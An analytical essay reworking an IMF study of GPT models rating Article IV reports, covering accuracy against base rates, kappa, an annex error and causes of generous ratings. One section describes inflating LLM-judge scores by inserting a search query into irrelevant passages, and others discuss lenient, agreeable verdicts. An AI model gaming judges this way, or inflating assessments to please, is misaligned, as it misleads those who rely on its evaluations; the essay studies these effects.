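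The Conversable Economist blog post *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) quotes the details of one test. The IMF team asked ChatGPT 25 times for a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the Fund's main forecasting publication. When the team repeated the request ten times in one conversation, 34 percent of the responses were correct, compared with 17 percent across ten separate conversations. Marking ten tables right or wrong could not produce these percentages, so the team presumably scored individual figures.

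Supplying the source did not solve the problem. When the team loaded the publication itself into ChatGPT for the last five attempts, accuracy fell from 17 to 14 percent. That drop may mean nothing, because five attempts at a single request are not much evidence.

The kind of answer probably affects accuracy as much as the document does. The request called for 56 exact numbers, one per year for seven countries over eight years, and a figure off by a tenth is wrong. A yes/no question about coverage is easier to get right, because the model can miss several relevant passages and still answer correctly if it finds one.

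To fix this, Tebrake and colleagues propose using the model to look up numbers instead of generating them. In their system, also called StatGPT, the model turns the user's question into a query to an official database, which returns the published figure. The model can still misinterpret the question.

Ganum and Atashbar asked yes/no questions, so their results don't show how accurately a model copies figures. A model may correctly answer that a report gives the banks' capital ratio and still copy the ratio wrongly.

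## What the accuracy of the ratings means

The 71 to 75 percent accuracy that Ganum and Atashbar found for 2024 is the share of reports that a model and the economists both rated strong (3 or higher) or both rated weak. Whether that is a good result depends heavily on how many reports were strong. The paper does not give that number, but readers can calculate it from the other figures.

### The cut-off at 3

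A model that gives a report 3.0 is right if the economists give it 4.0 but wrong if they give it 2.9. Even smaller differences can matter because the overall rating is an average. Suppose the economists give a report 3.0 for its baseline, 3.0 for its risks and 2.9 for its policy advice. The average is 2.97, which makes the report weak. A model that gives 3.0 for all three is then wrong because of a tenth of a point on one question.

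A cut-off can be justified, because a department that wants to know which reports need more work has to draw a line somewhere and cares more about which side a report falls on than about its exact rating. But Ganum and Atashbar do not explain why they chose 3 or show how a different cut-off would change the results.

The position of the line matters because many of the models' ratings are probably close to it. o1 and GPT-5 gave many ratings in the upper middle of the scale. In the repeat run on 35 countries' reports, which used the same reports and prompt, only 83 percent of GPT-4.1's ratings stayed on the same side of 3. The figure for GPT-4o was 88 percent, but this is weak evidence of consistency because that model rates nearly every report above 3.

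With two categories, there are four possible outcomes for each report:

| | Economists rate it strong | Economists rate it weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Model rates it strong** | Strong report recognised (true positive, TP) | Weak report passed as strong (false positive, FP) |
| **Model rates it weak** | Strong report missed (false negative, FN) | Weak report caught (true negative, TN) |

Ganum and Atashbar calculate four measures from these counts:

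- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "strong" ratings that the economists agree with. Recall is the share of the reports the economists rated "strong" that the model also rated "strong". A model that rates everything 4 gets perfect recall but low precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one, so perfect recall cannot make up for very poor precision.

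Anyone using a model to find reports with problems would first want to know the share of weak reports it catches, TN / (TN + FP). Ganum and Atashbar do not report this share.

### Accuracy by year

The annex to the paper gives these accuracy figures for the overall rating:

| Year | Reports | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 35 | 47% | 50% | 57% | 46% |
| 2017 | 59 | 28% | 46% | 54% | 36% |
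| 2018 | 63 | 28% | 49% | 63% | 38% |
| 2019 | 64 | 19% | 44% | 55% | 34% |
| 2022 | 71 | 27% | 56% | 59% | 44% |
| 2023 | 118 | 53% | 74% | 74% | 61% |
| 2024 | 133 | 59% | 75% | 71% | 72% |

All four models did much better on the reports from 2023 and 2024 than on the older ones. GPT-4o's accuracy nearly doubled between the 2022 and 2023 reports, and o1's rose by 18 points.

Each column shows results for a single model, so better technology cannot explain the rise. Either the later reports were easier for the models to judge, or something else about the reports changed.

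### How many reports were strong

The share of strong reports, or the base rate, changed most. Ganum and Atashbar do not publish it, so the shares below are calculated from the rounded figures in their annex.

Let P be the share of strong reports, A the accuracy, p the precision and R the recall, all written as fractions. The strong reports that the model recognises make up R × P of all reports. For every p correct "strong" ratings there are 1 − p incorrect ones, so the weak reports passed as strong make up R × P × (1 − p)/p. The strong reports that the model misses make up P × (1 − R). Those are the only two kinds of error, so together they equal 1 − A:

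1 − A = P × [R(1 − p)/p + 1 − R]

P = (1 − A) / [R(1 − p)/p + 1 − R]

For 2024, GPT-4o has an accuracy of 0.59, a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 1. The share of strong reports is therefore 0.41 / (0.43/0.57), or 0.54.

The base rate shows how well a program could do without reading anything. In a year when 27 percent of reports were strong, calling every report weak would be 73 percent accurate. GPT-4o's figures give these results:

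| Year | Strong reports | Best constant answer | Its accuracy | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45% | Weak | 55% | GPT-4.1, 57% |
| 2017 | 27% | Weak | 73% | GPT-4.1, 54% |
| 2018 | 28% | Weak | 72% | GPT-4.1, 63% |
| 2019 | 19% | Weak | 81% | GPT-4.1, 55% |
| 2022 | 24% | Weak | 76% | GPT-4.1, 59% |
| 2023 | 47% | Weak | 53% | o1 and GPT-4.1, 74% |
| 2024 | 54% | Strong | 54% | o1, 75% |

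In 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2022, calling every report weak would have been more accurate than every model, by 9 to 26 percentage points. In 2016, GPT-4.1 beat that approach by about one report. The advanced models clearly did better only in 2023 and 2024. In 2023, o1 and GPT-4.1 led by 21 points, and in 2024, all three advanced models led by 17 to 21 points. Over all 543 reports, calling every report weak would have been about 62 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4.1, 61 for o1, 52 for GPT-5 and 41 for GPT-4o.

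Comparing the models with a program that always gives the same answer is a little unfair to them. A program that calls every report weak never finds a good one, so nobody would use it, and whoever writes it must know in advance which answer is more common. But the comparison shows that accuracy figures from different years are not directly comparable. GPT-4.1 for 2022 and GPT-4o for 2024 both scored 59 percent, but the first score is 17 points below that of the constant answer and the second is 5 points above it.

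Rounding has little effect on these base rates. For each year, applying the same formula to all four models' figures gives results within about two points of one another. The results should be close because each model is compared with the same economists' ratings.

### What lifted the later results

Accuracy is a weighted average of two rates, the share of strong reports that the model classifies as strong and the share of weak reports that it classifies as weak. The weights are the shares of strong and weak reports among all the reports. If the model classifies strong reports correctly more often than weak ones, its accuracy rises whenever strong reports become more common, even if both rates stay the same.

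All four models fit that description. In 2022, o1 recognised all 17 strong reports but caught only about 23 of the 54 weak ones, or 43 percent. Applied to the 2024 mix of reports, the same two rates give an accuracy of 0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.43, or 74 percent. The calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Accuracy in 2022 | 2022 rates applied to the 2024 mix | Accuracy in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
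| GPT-4o | 27% | 56% | 59% |
| o1 | 56% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 66% | 72% |

The change in the mix of reports accounts for nearly all of o1's improvement between the 2022 and 2024 reports. Without that change, GPT-4.1 would have done worse on the 2024 reports than on the 2022 ones. GPT-5 got somewhat better at separating strong reports from weak ones, but most of its improvement also came from the change in the mix.

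Over a longer period, o1's results did improve somewhat. It caught about 28 percent of the weak reports from 2017 and 57 percent of those from 2024, while GPT-4.1 went only from about 44 to 52 percent.

Precision also depends on the base rate. o1's precision doubled from 35 percent on the 2022 reports to 71 percent on the 2024 reports, mainly because the economists rated more of the reports as strong. Ganum and Atashbar suggest in a footnote that the reports themselves may have changed. This fits the figures better than their other suggestion, that recent models may be becoming more balanced, because the figures they cite compare the same model on reports from different years. The economists' standards could also have changed.

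### Two sets of figures for GPT-4.1

The annex gives two sets of accuracy figures for GPT-4.1 on the reports from 2016 to 2019. A table comparing all the models gives 50, 46, 49 and 44 percent. A separate table for GPT-4.1 gives 57, 54, 63 and 55 percent, which are the figures used here.

The base-rate formula shows that the higher set of accuracy figures is more likely to be right. For 2018, an accuracy of 63 percent, together with GPT-4.1's precision and recall, implies that 29 percent of the reports were strong. The other models' figures imply 28 or 29 percent. An accuracy of 49 percent would imply that 40 percent were strong, which cannot be correct if all the models were compared with the same economists' ratings. The lower figures also fail this test in the other three years.

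The figures are also identical to o1's for those years, so someone probably copied the wrong column. The annex's exact match rates for GPT-4.1 from 2016 to 2019 are also the same as o1's and may contain the same mistake.

Because of the error, the comparison table shows o1 and GPT-4.1 tied on the early reports, although GPT-4.1 was actually 7 to 14 points more accurate.

### Hits and errors in 2024

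The 2024 results are the most useful guide to how the models perform, since that year has the most reports and a fairly even split between strong and weak. Ganum and Atashbar give only percentages, but it is possible to recover the counts behind them. If each model rated all 133 reports, only one division, 72 strong and 61 weak, fits the rounded accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores of all four models. It gives these counts:

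| | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reports recognised | 72 | 65 | 63 | 70 |
| Strong reports missed | 0 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Weak reports passed as strong | 55 | 26 | 29 | 35 |
| Weak reports caught | 6 | 35 | 32 | 26 |
| Precision | 57% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| Recall | 100% | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| F1 | 72% | 80% | 77% | 79% |
| Share of weak reports caught | 10% | 57% | 52% | 43% |
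| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The models rated too generously, so nearly all their errors were weak reports passed as strong. o1, the best of the four, passed 26 of the 61 weak reports, and GPT-5 passed more than half. GPT-4o gave 127 of the 133 reports a rating of 3 or higher, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it could tell strong reports from weak ones.

A "weak" rating was more reliable than a "strong" one. When o1 rated a report as weak, the economists agreed in 35 of 42 cases, or 83 percent. They agreed with GPT-5's weak ratings in 26 of 28 cases, or 93 percent. When o1 rated a report as strong, the economists agreed 71 percent of the time, compared with an expected 54 percent for a report picked at random.

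The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. Ganum and Atashbar take scores of 77 to 80 percent as a sign of balanced performance, since a model needs fairly high precision and recall to reach them. But in 2024, a model that called every report strong would have had a precision of 54 percent and a recall of 100 percent, for an F1 of 70 percent. o1 scored 10 points above that, and GPT-4o only 2. F1 doesn't count the weak reports that a model correctly identifies, so it is a better measure of how well a model finds strong reports than of how well it finds weak ones.

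Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, accounts for all four outcomes. o1 rated 91 reports as strong and 42 as weak, while the economists rated 72 as strong and 61 as weak. If o1 had assigned its 91 "strong" ratings at random, it would have agreed with the economists on 51.5 percent of reports. It agreed on 75.2 percent, so kappa is (0.752 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515), or 0.49. This means o1 got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, while GPT-4o got about a tenth of the way.

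People often use kappa to compare two raters of equal standing, but it also works when one rater's answers are the standard. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that if we treat a human coder's answers as correct, agreement is the same as accuracy, and kappa is accuracy corrected for chance. Weather forecasters use the same formula to make this correction, because a forecaster in a desert can be right most days by always predicting no rain.

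Researchers have not agreed on how high kappa must be to be good enough. Under one common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, but the rule's inventors based it on their own opinion. Kappa also doesn't distinguish between missing a strong report and passing a weak one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have nearly the same kappa, although GPT-4.1 missed nine strong reports and GPT-5 missed only two. GPT-5 also passed six more weak reports than GPT-4.1 did.

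### Comparison with other tests of models as judges

The advanced models' accuracy of 71 to 75 percent is on the low side for models judging text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies in which models judge medical text, found 13 studies that reported how often the model agreed with experts. The rates ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83. But such rates depend on the number of categories and how common each one is, as in the IMF study. In one study in the review, 80 percent agreement came with a kappa of only 0.59.

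In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges on three standard sets of questions. One set, JudgeBench, has 350 items on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and for each item the judge picks the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4.1 was right 75 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly o1's result on the 2024 reports. GPT-4o was right 67 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.31.

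Newer models did far better on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was right 96 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. We can't infer from this how it would rate an Article IV report, because JudgeBench items have objectively correct answers, while rating macrofinancial coverage is a matter of judgement. But the improvement suggests that results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

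Norman and colleagues also warn against relying on consistency. Two of the models they tested gave nearly the same verdicts each time they saw the same items, but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Similarly, a model that gave every Article IV report a rating of 3.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless as a reviewer.

### Which model did best

o1 was the most accurate model on the 2024 reports, but its lead is too small to settle the order of the three advanced models. It was right about 100 reports, GPT-5 about 96 and GPT-4.1 about 95.

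Although the 133 reports are close to a full year's output, anyone choosing a model for future reports has to treat them as a sample. For a sample of n reports, the usual 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy A is 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n). For o1, with A = 0.75 and n = 133, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way. Its accuracy on similar reports could plausibly be from 68 to 82 percent, a range that includes the accuracies of both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

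*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that the usual formula tends to give margins that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In its simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends instead, gives 67 to 82 percent for o1, so the correction is small here.

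Two models can differ in accuracy even if their margins of error overlap. Because all the models rated the same reports, a direct comparison that uses only the reports exactly one of the two models rated correctly can be more precise. Ganum and Atashbar do not publish this comparison, but the totals limit what it could show.

The evidence for o1 is strongest if it was right about every report GPT-4.1 got right, plus five more. Even then, if the models were equally good, each of those five reports would be like a coin toss, and one model would win all five about 6 percent of the time, so the lead would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Each model was probably right about some reports that the other got wrong, which would make a lead of five even weaker evidence. Ganum and Atashbar link o1's better results to its step-by-step reasoning, but a lead of four or five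 reports is weak support for any explanation.

The models' own randomness also affects the results. If one in six of GPT-4.1's ratings crosses the threshold on a second run, about 22 of the 133 reports would be rated differently. Many of these changes would cancel out, but the total could easily change by a few reports.

GPT-4o rated 78 reports correctly, 17 fewer than GPT-4.1. Even in the case most favourable to GPT-4o, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. GPT-4o was given a different prompt, which may account for part of the gap.

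GPT-5 was less accurate than o1 and GPT-4.1 on reports from every year before 2024. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than o1 in every year up to 2022 and equally accurate in 2023. GPT-4.1 would have been the best choice of the four for a mix of old and new reports, even though it came third in 2024.

A ranking from one task may not hold for another. Norman and colleagues ranked GPT-4o 8th of 21 models on MT-Bench, where the judge has to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, but 18th on JudgeBench.

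### Near matches

The cut-off ignores how far apart two ratings are, so Ganum and Atashbar also report near matches. For the overall rating in 2024, these were:

| Model | Within 0.5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | About 77% |
| o1 | About 70% | 97–98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 97–98% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 91% |

On this measure, GPT-4.1 did best and GPT-5 was the weakest of the advanced models. The models rank differently on accuracy because the same pair of ratings can meet one standard and miss the other. For example, ratings of 2.7 and 3.2 are a near match because they are within half a point of each other, but they fall on opposite sides of the line, while ratings of 3.1 and 3.9 fall on the same side but are too far apart to be a near match.

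The models' ratings were within one point of the economists' ratings for 97 to 98 percent of reports, but this is a lenient test. The scale runs only from 1 to 4, so one point is a third of its length. A model that rated every report 3.0 would be within one point of every strong report, since those run from 3.0 to 4.0. Strong reports made up 54 percent of the total in 2024. The model would also be within one point of every weak report that the economists rated 2.0 or higher. If three quarters of the weak reports were in that range, it would be within one point for 89 percent of that year's reports.

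Even ratings chosen at random are often close to each other. If the model and the economists each picked any value on the scale with equal probability, their ratings would be within one point of each other 56 percent of the time and within half a point 32 percent of the time. GPT-4o's ratings were within one point of the economists' for about 77 percent of the reports, but it identified only 6 of the 61 weak ones.

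Agreement within half a point is a stricter test, and the advanced models' 66 to 74 percent is well above the random figure. But it should also be compared with the result of a constant rating near the middle of the economists' ratings. That would do better than random rating, since the economists' ratings were probably not spread evenly over the scale. It is impossible to say how much better without their distribution.

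Ganum and Atashbar found that the near matches for the baseline, the risk assessment and the policy advice were similar to those for the overall rating. For emerging markets and low-income countries, o1's ratings were slightly more likely to be at least half a point away from the economists'.

None of these measures shows whether a model puts the reports in the right order. Suppose the economists rate three reports 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2, and a model rates them 2.9, 3.3 and 3.7. The model rates one of the two weak reports as strong, so its accuracy is 67 percent, but it puts all three in the right order. If the Fund wanted to find the ten weakest reports of the year, the ranking would matter more than the accuracy.

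*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a similar task, filling in a yes/no checklist on how well research papers reported their methods. The study ranked the papers by their number of yes answers and compared the models' ranking with the experts'. Despite errors on individual questions, the models often preserved the experts' order when the checklist kept only the questions on which models and experts mostly agreed.

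Ganum and Atashbar could run the same test on the ratings they already have by calculating the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the economists'. A high correlation would mean that even GPT-5, which rated 35 weak reports from 2024 as strong, could still help find the weakest reports.

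## Why the models rate reports too generously

Ganum and Atashbar use "optimism" for two patterns. The models rate reports higher on average than the economists do, and the models' ratings also vary less, with few very low ones. The two patterns affect different reports and need different corrections.

Suppose the economists rate four reports 2.0, 2.6, 3.2 and 3.6. A model that adds 0.4 to each rating gives 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.0. A model whose ratings are less spread out might give 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.5, which raises the weakest report by 0.7 and lowers the best by 0.1. Both models rate the second report as strong. Subtracting 0.4 would make the first model's ratings match the economists', but it would leave the second model's ratings too low for the two best reports and still too high for the worst.

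### A higher average and a narrower spread

GPT-4o's ratings were concentrated at the top of the scale. Those of o1 and GPT-5 clustered in the upper middle, with fewer top ratings than the economists gave and far fewer low ones. GPT-4.1's ratings were distributed most like the economists', and Ganum and Atashbar call it the most balanced of the models.

GPT-4.1 was still generous, as the shares of reports rated 3 or higher show. The models' shares follow from the published precision and recall figures (the table omits 2016, which has only 35 reports):

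| Year | Economists | GPT-4.1 | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27% | 63% | 78% | 92% |
| 2018 | 28% | 65% | 79% | 90% |
| 2019 | 19% | 61% | 72% | 84% |
| 2022 | 24% | 65% | 68% | 80% |
| 2023 | 47% | 64% | 66% | 81% |
| 2024 | 54% | 69% | 68% | 79% |

The gap between models and economists shrank from 36–65 percentage points in 2017 to 14–25 points in 2024, mostly because the economists gave more high ratings. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of reports the economists rated strong nearly doubled, while no model's share changed by more than about two points. If the reports got much better that year, the models' ratings did not reflect it. The size of the optimistic bias therefore depends heavily on the year measured.

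### What moves the ratings

Ganum and Atashbar also ran regressions to find out which characteristics of a report or country go with higher ratings. Each figure below is the average difference in the overall rating, on the scale from 1 to 4, after allowing for the year of the report:

| Characteristic | Economists | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income country (compared with advanced economy) | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
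| Emerging market (compared with advanced economy) | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| FSAP in the last five years | +0.41 | +0.47 | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| Report combined with an IMF lending programme | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Specialised macrofinancial review during drafting | +0.50 | +0.45 | +0.26 | +0.21 |
| Each additional "yes" on the yes/no questions | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| "Well-articulated view of systemic risk" | +0.58 | +1.33 | +0.77 | +0.60 |

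For every characteristic, the difference between groups of reports is in the same direction for all the raters. Except for systemic risk, the differences for o1 and GPT-5 are 36 to 69 percent as large as the economists'. A narrower spread of ratings would produce roughly this result, because it would also shrink the difference between any two groups of reports.

Ganum and Atashbar say that the gap between country groups appears narrower in the models' ratings than in the economists'. That is true of o1 and GPT-5, which put low-income countries about 0.4 points below advanced economies. GPT-4.1's gap of 0.85 is slightly wider than the economists' 0.77, and it remains wider when the regressions include all the characteristics at once (0.45 against 0.36), though both differences are small enough to be chance. So a model can rate too many reports as strong, as GPT-4.1 did, without narrowing the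 gap between rich and poor countries.

GPT-4.1's figure for systemic risk, 1.33, is more than twice the economists', but the two figures rest on different yes/no answers, so the gap may not mean that GPT-4.1 gives the topic more weight. The economists' regression covers 322 reports, the number for which their own answers exist. The models' regressions cover about 543, so they must use the models' answers. The 1.33 therefore means that GPT-4.1 gave much higher ratings to reports for which it had itself answered yes.

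The difference may also rest on very few reports. This answer and the year together account for only 8 percent of the variation in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 31 percent for o1. When a large difference explains so little of the variation, one of the two groups is usually tiny. GPT-4.1 most likely answered yes for nearly every report and gave very low ratings to the few exceptions.

There is a similar problem with the number of "yes" answers. The economists' regression on this number covers 546 reports, although their answers exist for only 322. Ganum and Atashbar may have used a model's answers instead, or filled in the missing years some other way, but they do not explain the difference.

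When a model gives its yes/no answers and its ratings in one reply, one can also influence the other. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this halo effect in models that graded school essays on several criteria. Asking for each score in a separate request cut the unexplained correlation between the scores from 0.31 to 0.16. Using separate requests in the IMF study would show how much of the link between systemic risk and the overall rating comes from asking for both in one reply.

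### Positive training text

Ganum and Atashbar offer four explanations for the generous ratings but do not test them against each other. The first is that the models learned from text containing more neutral or positive language than criticism. If that is the cause, the bias should already exist in a base model, before the further training that makes it helpful.

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models before and after that further training, which developers call alignment. The models scored translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. Their scores varied widely before alignment but bunched around 8 afterwards, whether or not the human scores did. On English–German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores (a measure of how sharply they cluster around one value) rose from 0.3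 to 128, compared with 1.5 for the human scores.

This counts against training text as the main cause of the bunching. It is weaker evidence about the high average, because base models are bad at following instructions and may have given nearly random scores that hid a bias. The aligned models' scores also matched people's scores better in most of the comparisons, despite the bunching. A better test would be to give IMF reports to the base and aligned versions of a large open model, with enough worked examples for the base version to do the task. If the base version also rated weak reports too highly, training text would be the more likely cause.

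### Training to be agreeable

The second explanation is that alignment may discourage harsh verdicts. If so, models should approve good work reliably but often fail to reject bad work, on many kinds of task.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found this leniency when 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models recognised over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5 percent, but it also wrongly rejected more valid feedback than any other model. A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19 percent of the invalid feedback, and rejecting an item whenever at least four models objected raised this only to 31 percent.

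The agreement figures in the IMF study show a similar pattern, with very high recall and many weak reports passed as strong. But other studies have found that some aligned models grade too harshly. In Sunkavalli's test, 12 models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam, and 11 of them were harsher than the human graders. On a 1,000-point scale, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human graders' to 189 below. On 1,400 English essays, all 11 models still available were harsher than two trained graders. None of the models came from OpenAI, but all were of the kind that developers train to be helpful.

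Results also differ between models on the same task. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 submissions to a machine learning conference. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third chosen for talks, the highest category. The median ratings were:

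| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Only Gemini was generous throughout. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from people on the rejected papers and posters, and were harsher on the best papers. All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but none distinguished posters from talks, and none used the ends of the scale, although people did. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), which used models to score other models' output, also found that Gemini gave scores 0.5 to 1 point higher than Claude and GPT did.

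A narrow range of ratings is therefore more common than a high average. Alignment is a plausible cause of the narrow range, given the before-and-after comparison by Sato and colleagues. But it can't be the whole cause of the high average, because the essay graders would then have been generous too.

One way to test for agreeableness would be to keep the IMF report the same and change only the stated reader of the rating. In one prompt, that reader would be the country team that wrote the report, and in the other, an auditor who never meets the team. If agreeableness raises the ratings, the first prompt should produce higher ones.

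### Credit for keywords

A model may also give credit because a report has a section on systemic risk, without assessing what the section contains. If so, its ratings would depend more on the number of topics covered than on the quality of the analysis.

The regressions give this explanation some support. The number of "yes" answers and the year together explain 48 to 55 percent of the variation in the three advanced models' ratings and 39 percent in the economists'. However, the models' own answers may have influenced their ratings, and it is unclear whose answers the economists' figure uses. On question A28, the models counted a passing mention as coverage, which also fits the explanation, but on climate risk the newer models made the opposite error.

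Experiments that change the text are more informative. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. The models rated 45 to 67 percent of the passages higher than people did and 5 to 12 percent lower. The team then added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. When that sentence was the query itself, such as "do goldfish grow", the models often gave the passage the top score. Gemma did so for most of the passages, Mistral and Qwen less often. A meaningless sentence containing the words of the query also raised some scores, though Qwen's mostly stayed at zero.

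Larger models may be harder to fool. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly harmless padding biased eight models that compared answers. The bias fell from 0.55 for the smallest model to about 0.13 for the best ones.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the IMF's task. The study used 58 journal articles that staff at the University of Sheffield's Information School had submitted for internal review. Colleagues had rated each one on a four-level scale. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the articles from 1 to 4, using the official criteria of Britain's national research assessment. Each model scored each version of an article 30 times, and the team averaged the scores.

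The scores correlated moderately with the department's levels, about equally well whether the models received the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models guess quality instead of evaluating it, since nobody can check an article's methods from its abstract. The study covered only 58 articles, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the full text.

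The full text made the scores higher. The lowest average that either GPT model gave any article was 2.89 with the full text, compared with 2.13 with the abstract alone. With the full text, GPT-4o gave the three articles on the lowest level averages of 3.03, 3.10 and 3.17, and it also gave one article on the top level 3.17. Reading more of the authors' own account of their work seems to have made the models more positive without making them more accurate.

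Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models take a paper's claims about its importance at face value. In one case the human reviewer thought the results would matter only where the research was done, while Gemini credited the study with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Models could overrate an Article IV report for the same reason, because it presents its analysis with confidence and does not mention that the link between house prices and bank capital is missing.

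Ganum and Atashbar could easily repeat this test by giving the models only each report's opening summary. If those ratings matched the economists' ratings as closely as the full-report ratings did, the models would not be following the argument from the risk assessment to the policy advice. A second test would add headings and stock phrases about systemic risk to weak reports, but no new analysis, so any rise in the ratings would be credit for keywords.

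### Reports rated one at a time

The last explanation is that economists who review many reports may grade on a curve, spreading their ratings out so that an average report gets a middling score. The model reads each report separately and can compare it only with the examples in the prompt.

If economists compare reports with each other while a model checks each one against a basic standard, that would explain a difference in spread well. The economists would use the low end of the scale even when every report meets the standard, while the model could reasonably rate them all 3 or higher. The model's ratings would then not necessarily be too generous, because they would measure something different.

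But the economists cannot have used a strict curve for each year, because the share of reports they rated strong ranged from 19 to 54 percent. They could have used a looser one, for example by comparing a report with others on similar countries. A curve is also hard to reconcile with the conference experiment, where human reviewers used the whole scale, unlike the models, even though conference reviewers usually see only a few submissions.

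One could test the explanation by having a model rate the same report twice, once alone and once in a batch of ten that the economists had rated from very weak to very strong. If weak reports got lower ratings in the batch than alone, that would show that the lack of comparison matters. In the reverse test, economists would rate a few reports without seeing the rest, comparing each with a written description of every score.

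Of the four explanations, agreeableness is the best supported for the narrow spread of ratings, and credit for keywords is the best supported for the high ratings of weak reports. No study has isolated either effect on IMF reports. Ganum and Atashbar also mention human reviewers' private knowledge, which could lead them to rate a report lower for reasons that aren't in its text.

### Changing the prompt or the scale

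The revised IMF prompt already contained one remedy, scored examples, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of the newer models. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested models that judge whether answers comply with human rights. With examples, the Arabic-language model Fanar became less lenient, missing about five violations for every false alarm instead of 14 to 20. Across all the models tested, however, examples did not consistently bring verdicts closer to people's.

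Asking for strictness is simpler but can make a model far too harsh. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of computer science exams, the model GLM-4-32B was on average half a point too generous with neutral instructions. When told to be "strict", it became 9.4 points too harsh, and its typical error more than tripled. The word "rigorous" left it almost unbiased. Because words with such similar meanings can have such different effects, a stricter prompt needs testing against human ratings, like any other change.

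The rating scale could also be changed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Sato and colleagues found that ratings from most of the models they tested bunched less on a 1–5 scale, though the range that gave the best agreement varied. The IMF questionnaire uses steps of 0.1, which may be finer than the models can use. Whole or half points would be easy to try.

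### Ranking and reference reports

Ganum and Atashbar propose giving a model several reports at once so that it can rank them. Ranking avoids the problem of a high average, because ten reports can't all come first. It also makes small differences useful. A score of 3.05 means little on its own, but it matters if most other reports got 3.00.

A model can rank reports only if it can tell them apart. Gemini gave a score of 3 in 95 percent of its 1,740 readings of the Sheffield articles as PDFs, so its scores barely separate the articles unless many are averaged. Direct comparisons have a similar limit. Yu and colleagues showed their four models pairs of passages in both orders and counted a pair as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. Consistent choices were right 85 to 93 percent of the time, but 24 to 45 percent of the pairs were ties.

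Comparing every pair among the 133 reports from 2024 would take 8,778 comparisons, or twice that if each pair were compared in both orders. A sorting method that compares each report with only a few others would need roughly 900. The resulting ranking would show which reports were the weakest of the year, but not whether any of them was bad. If all the reports improved, the ranking could stay the same.

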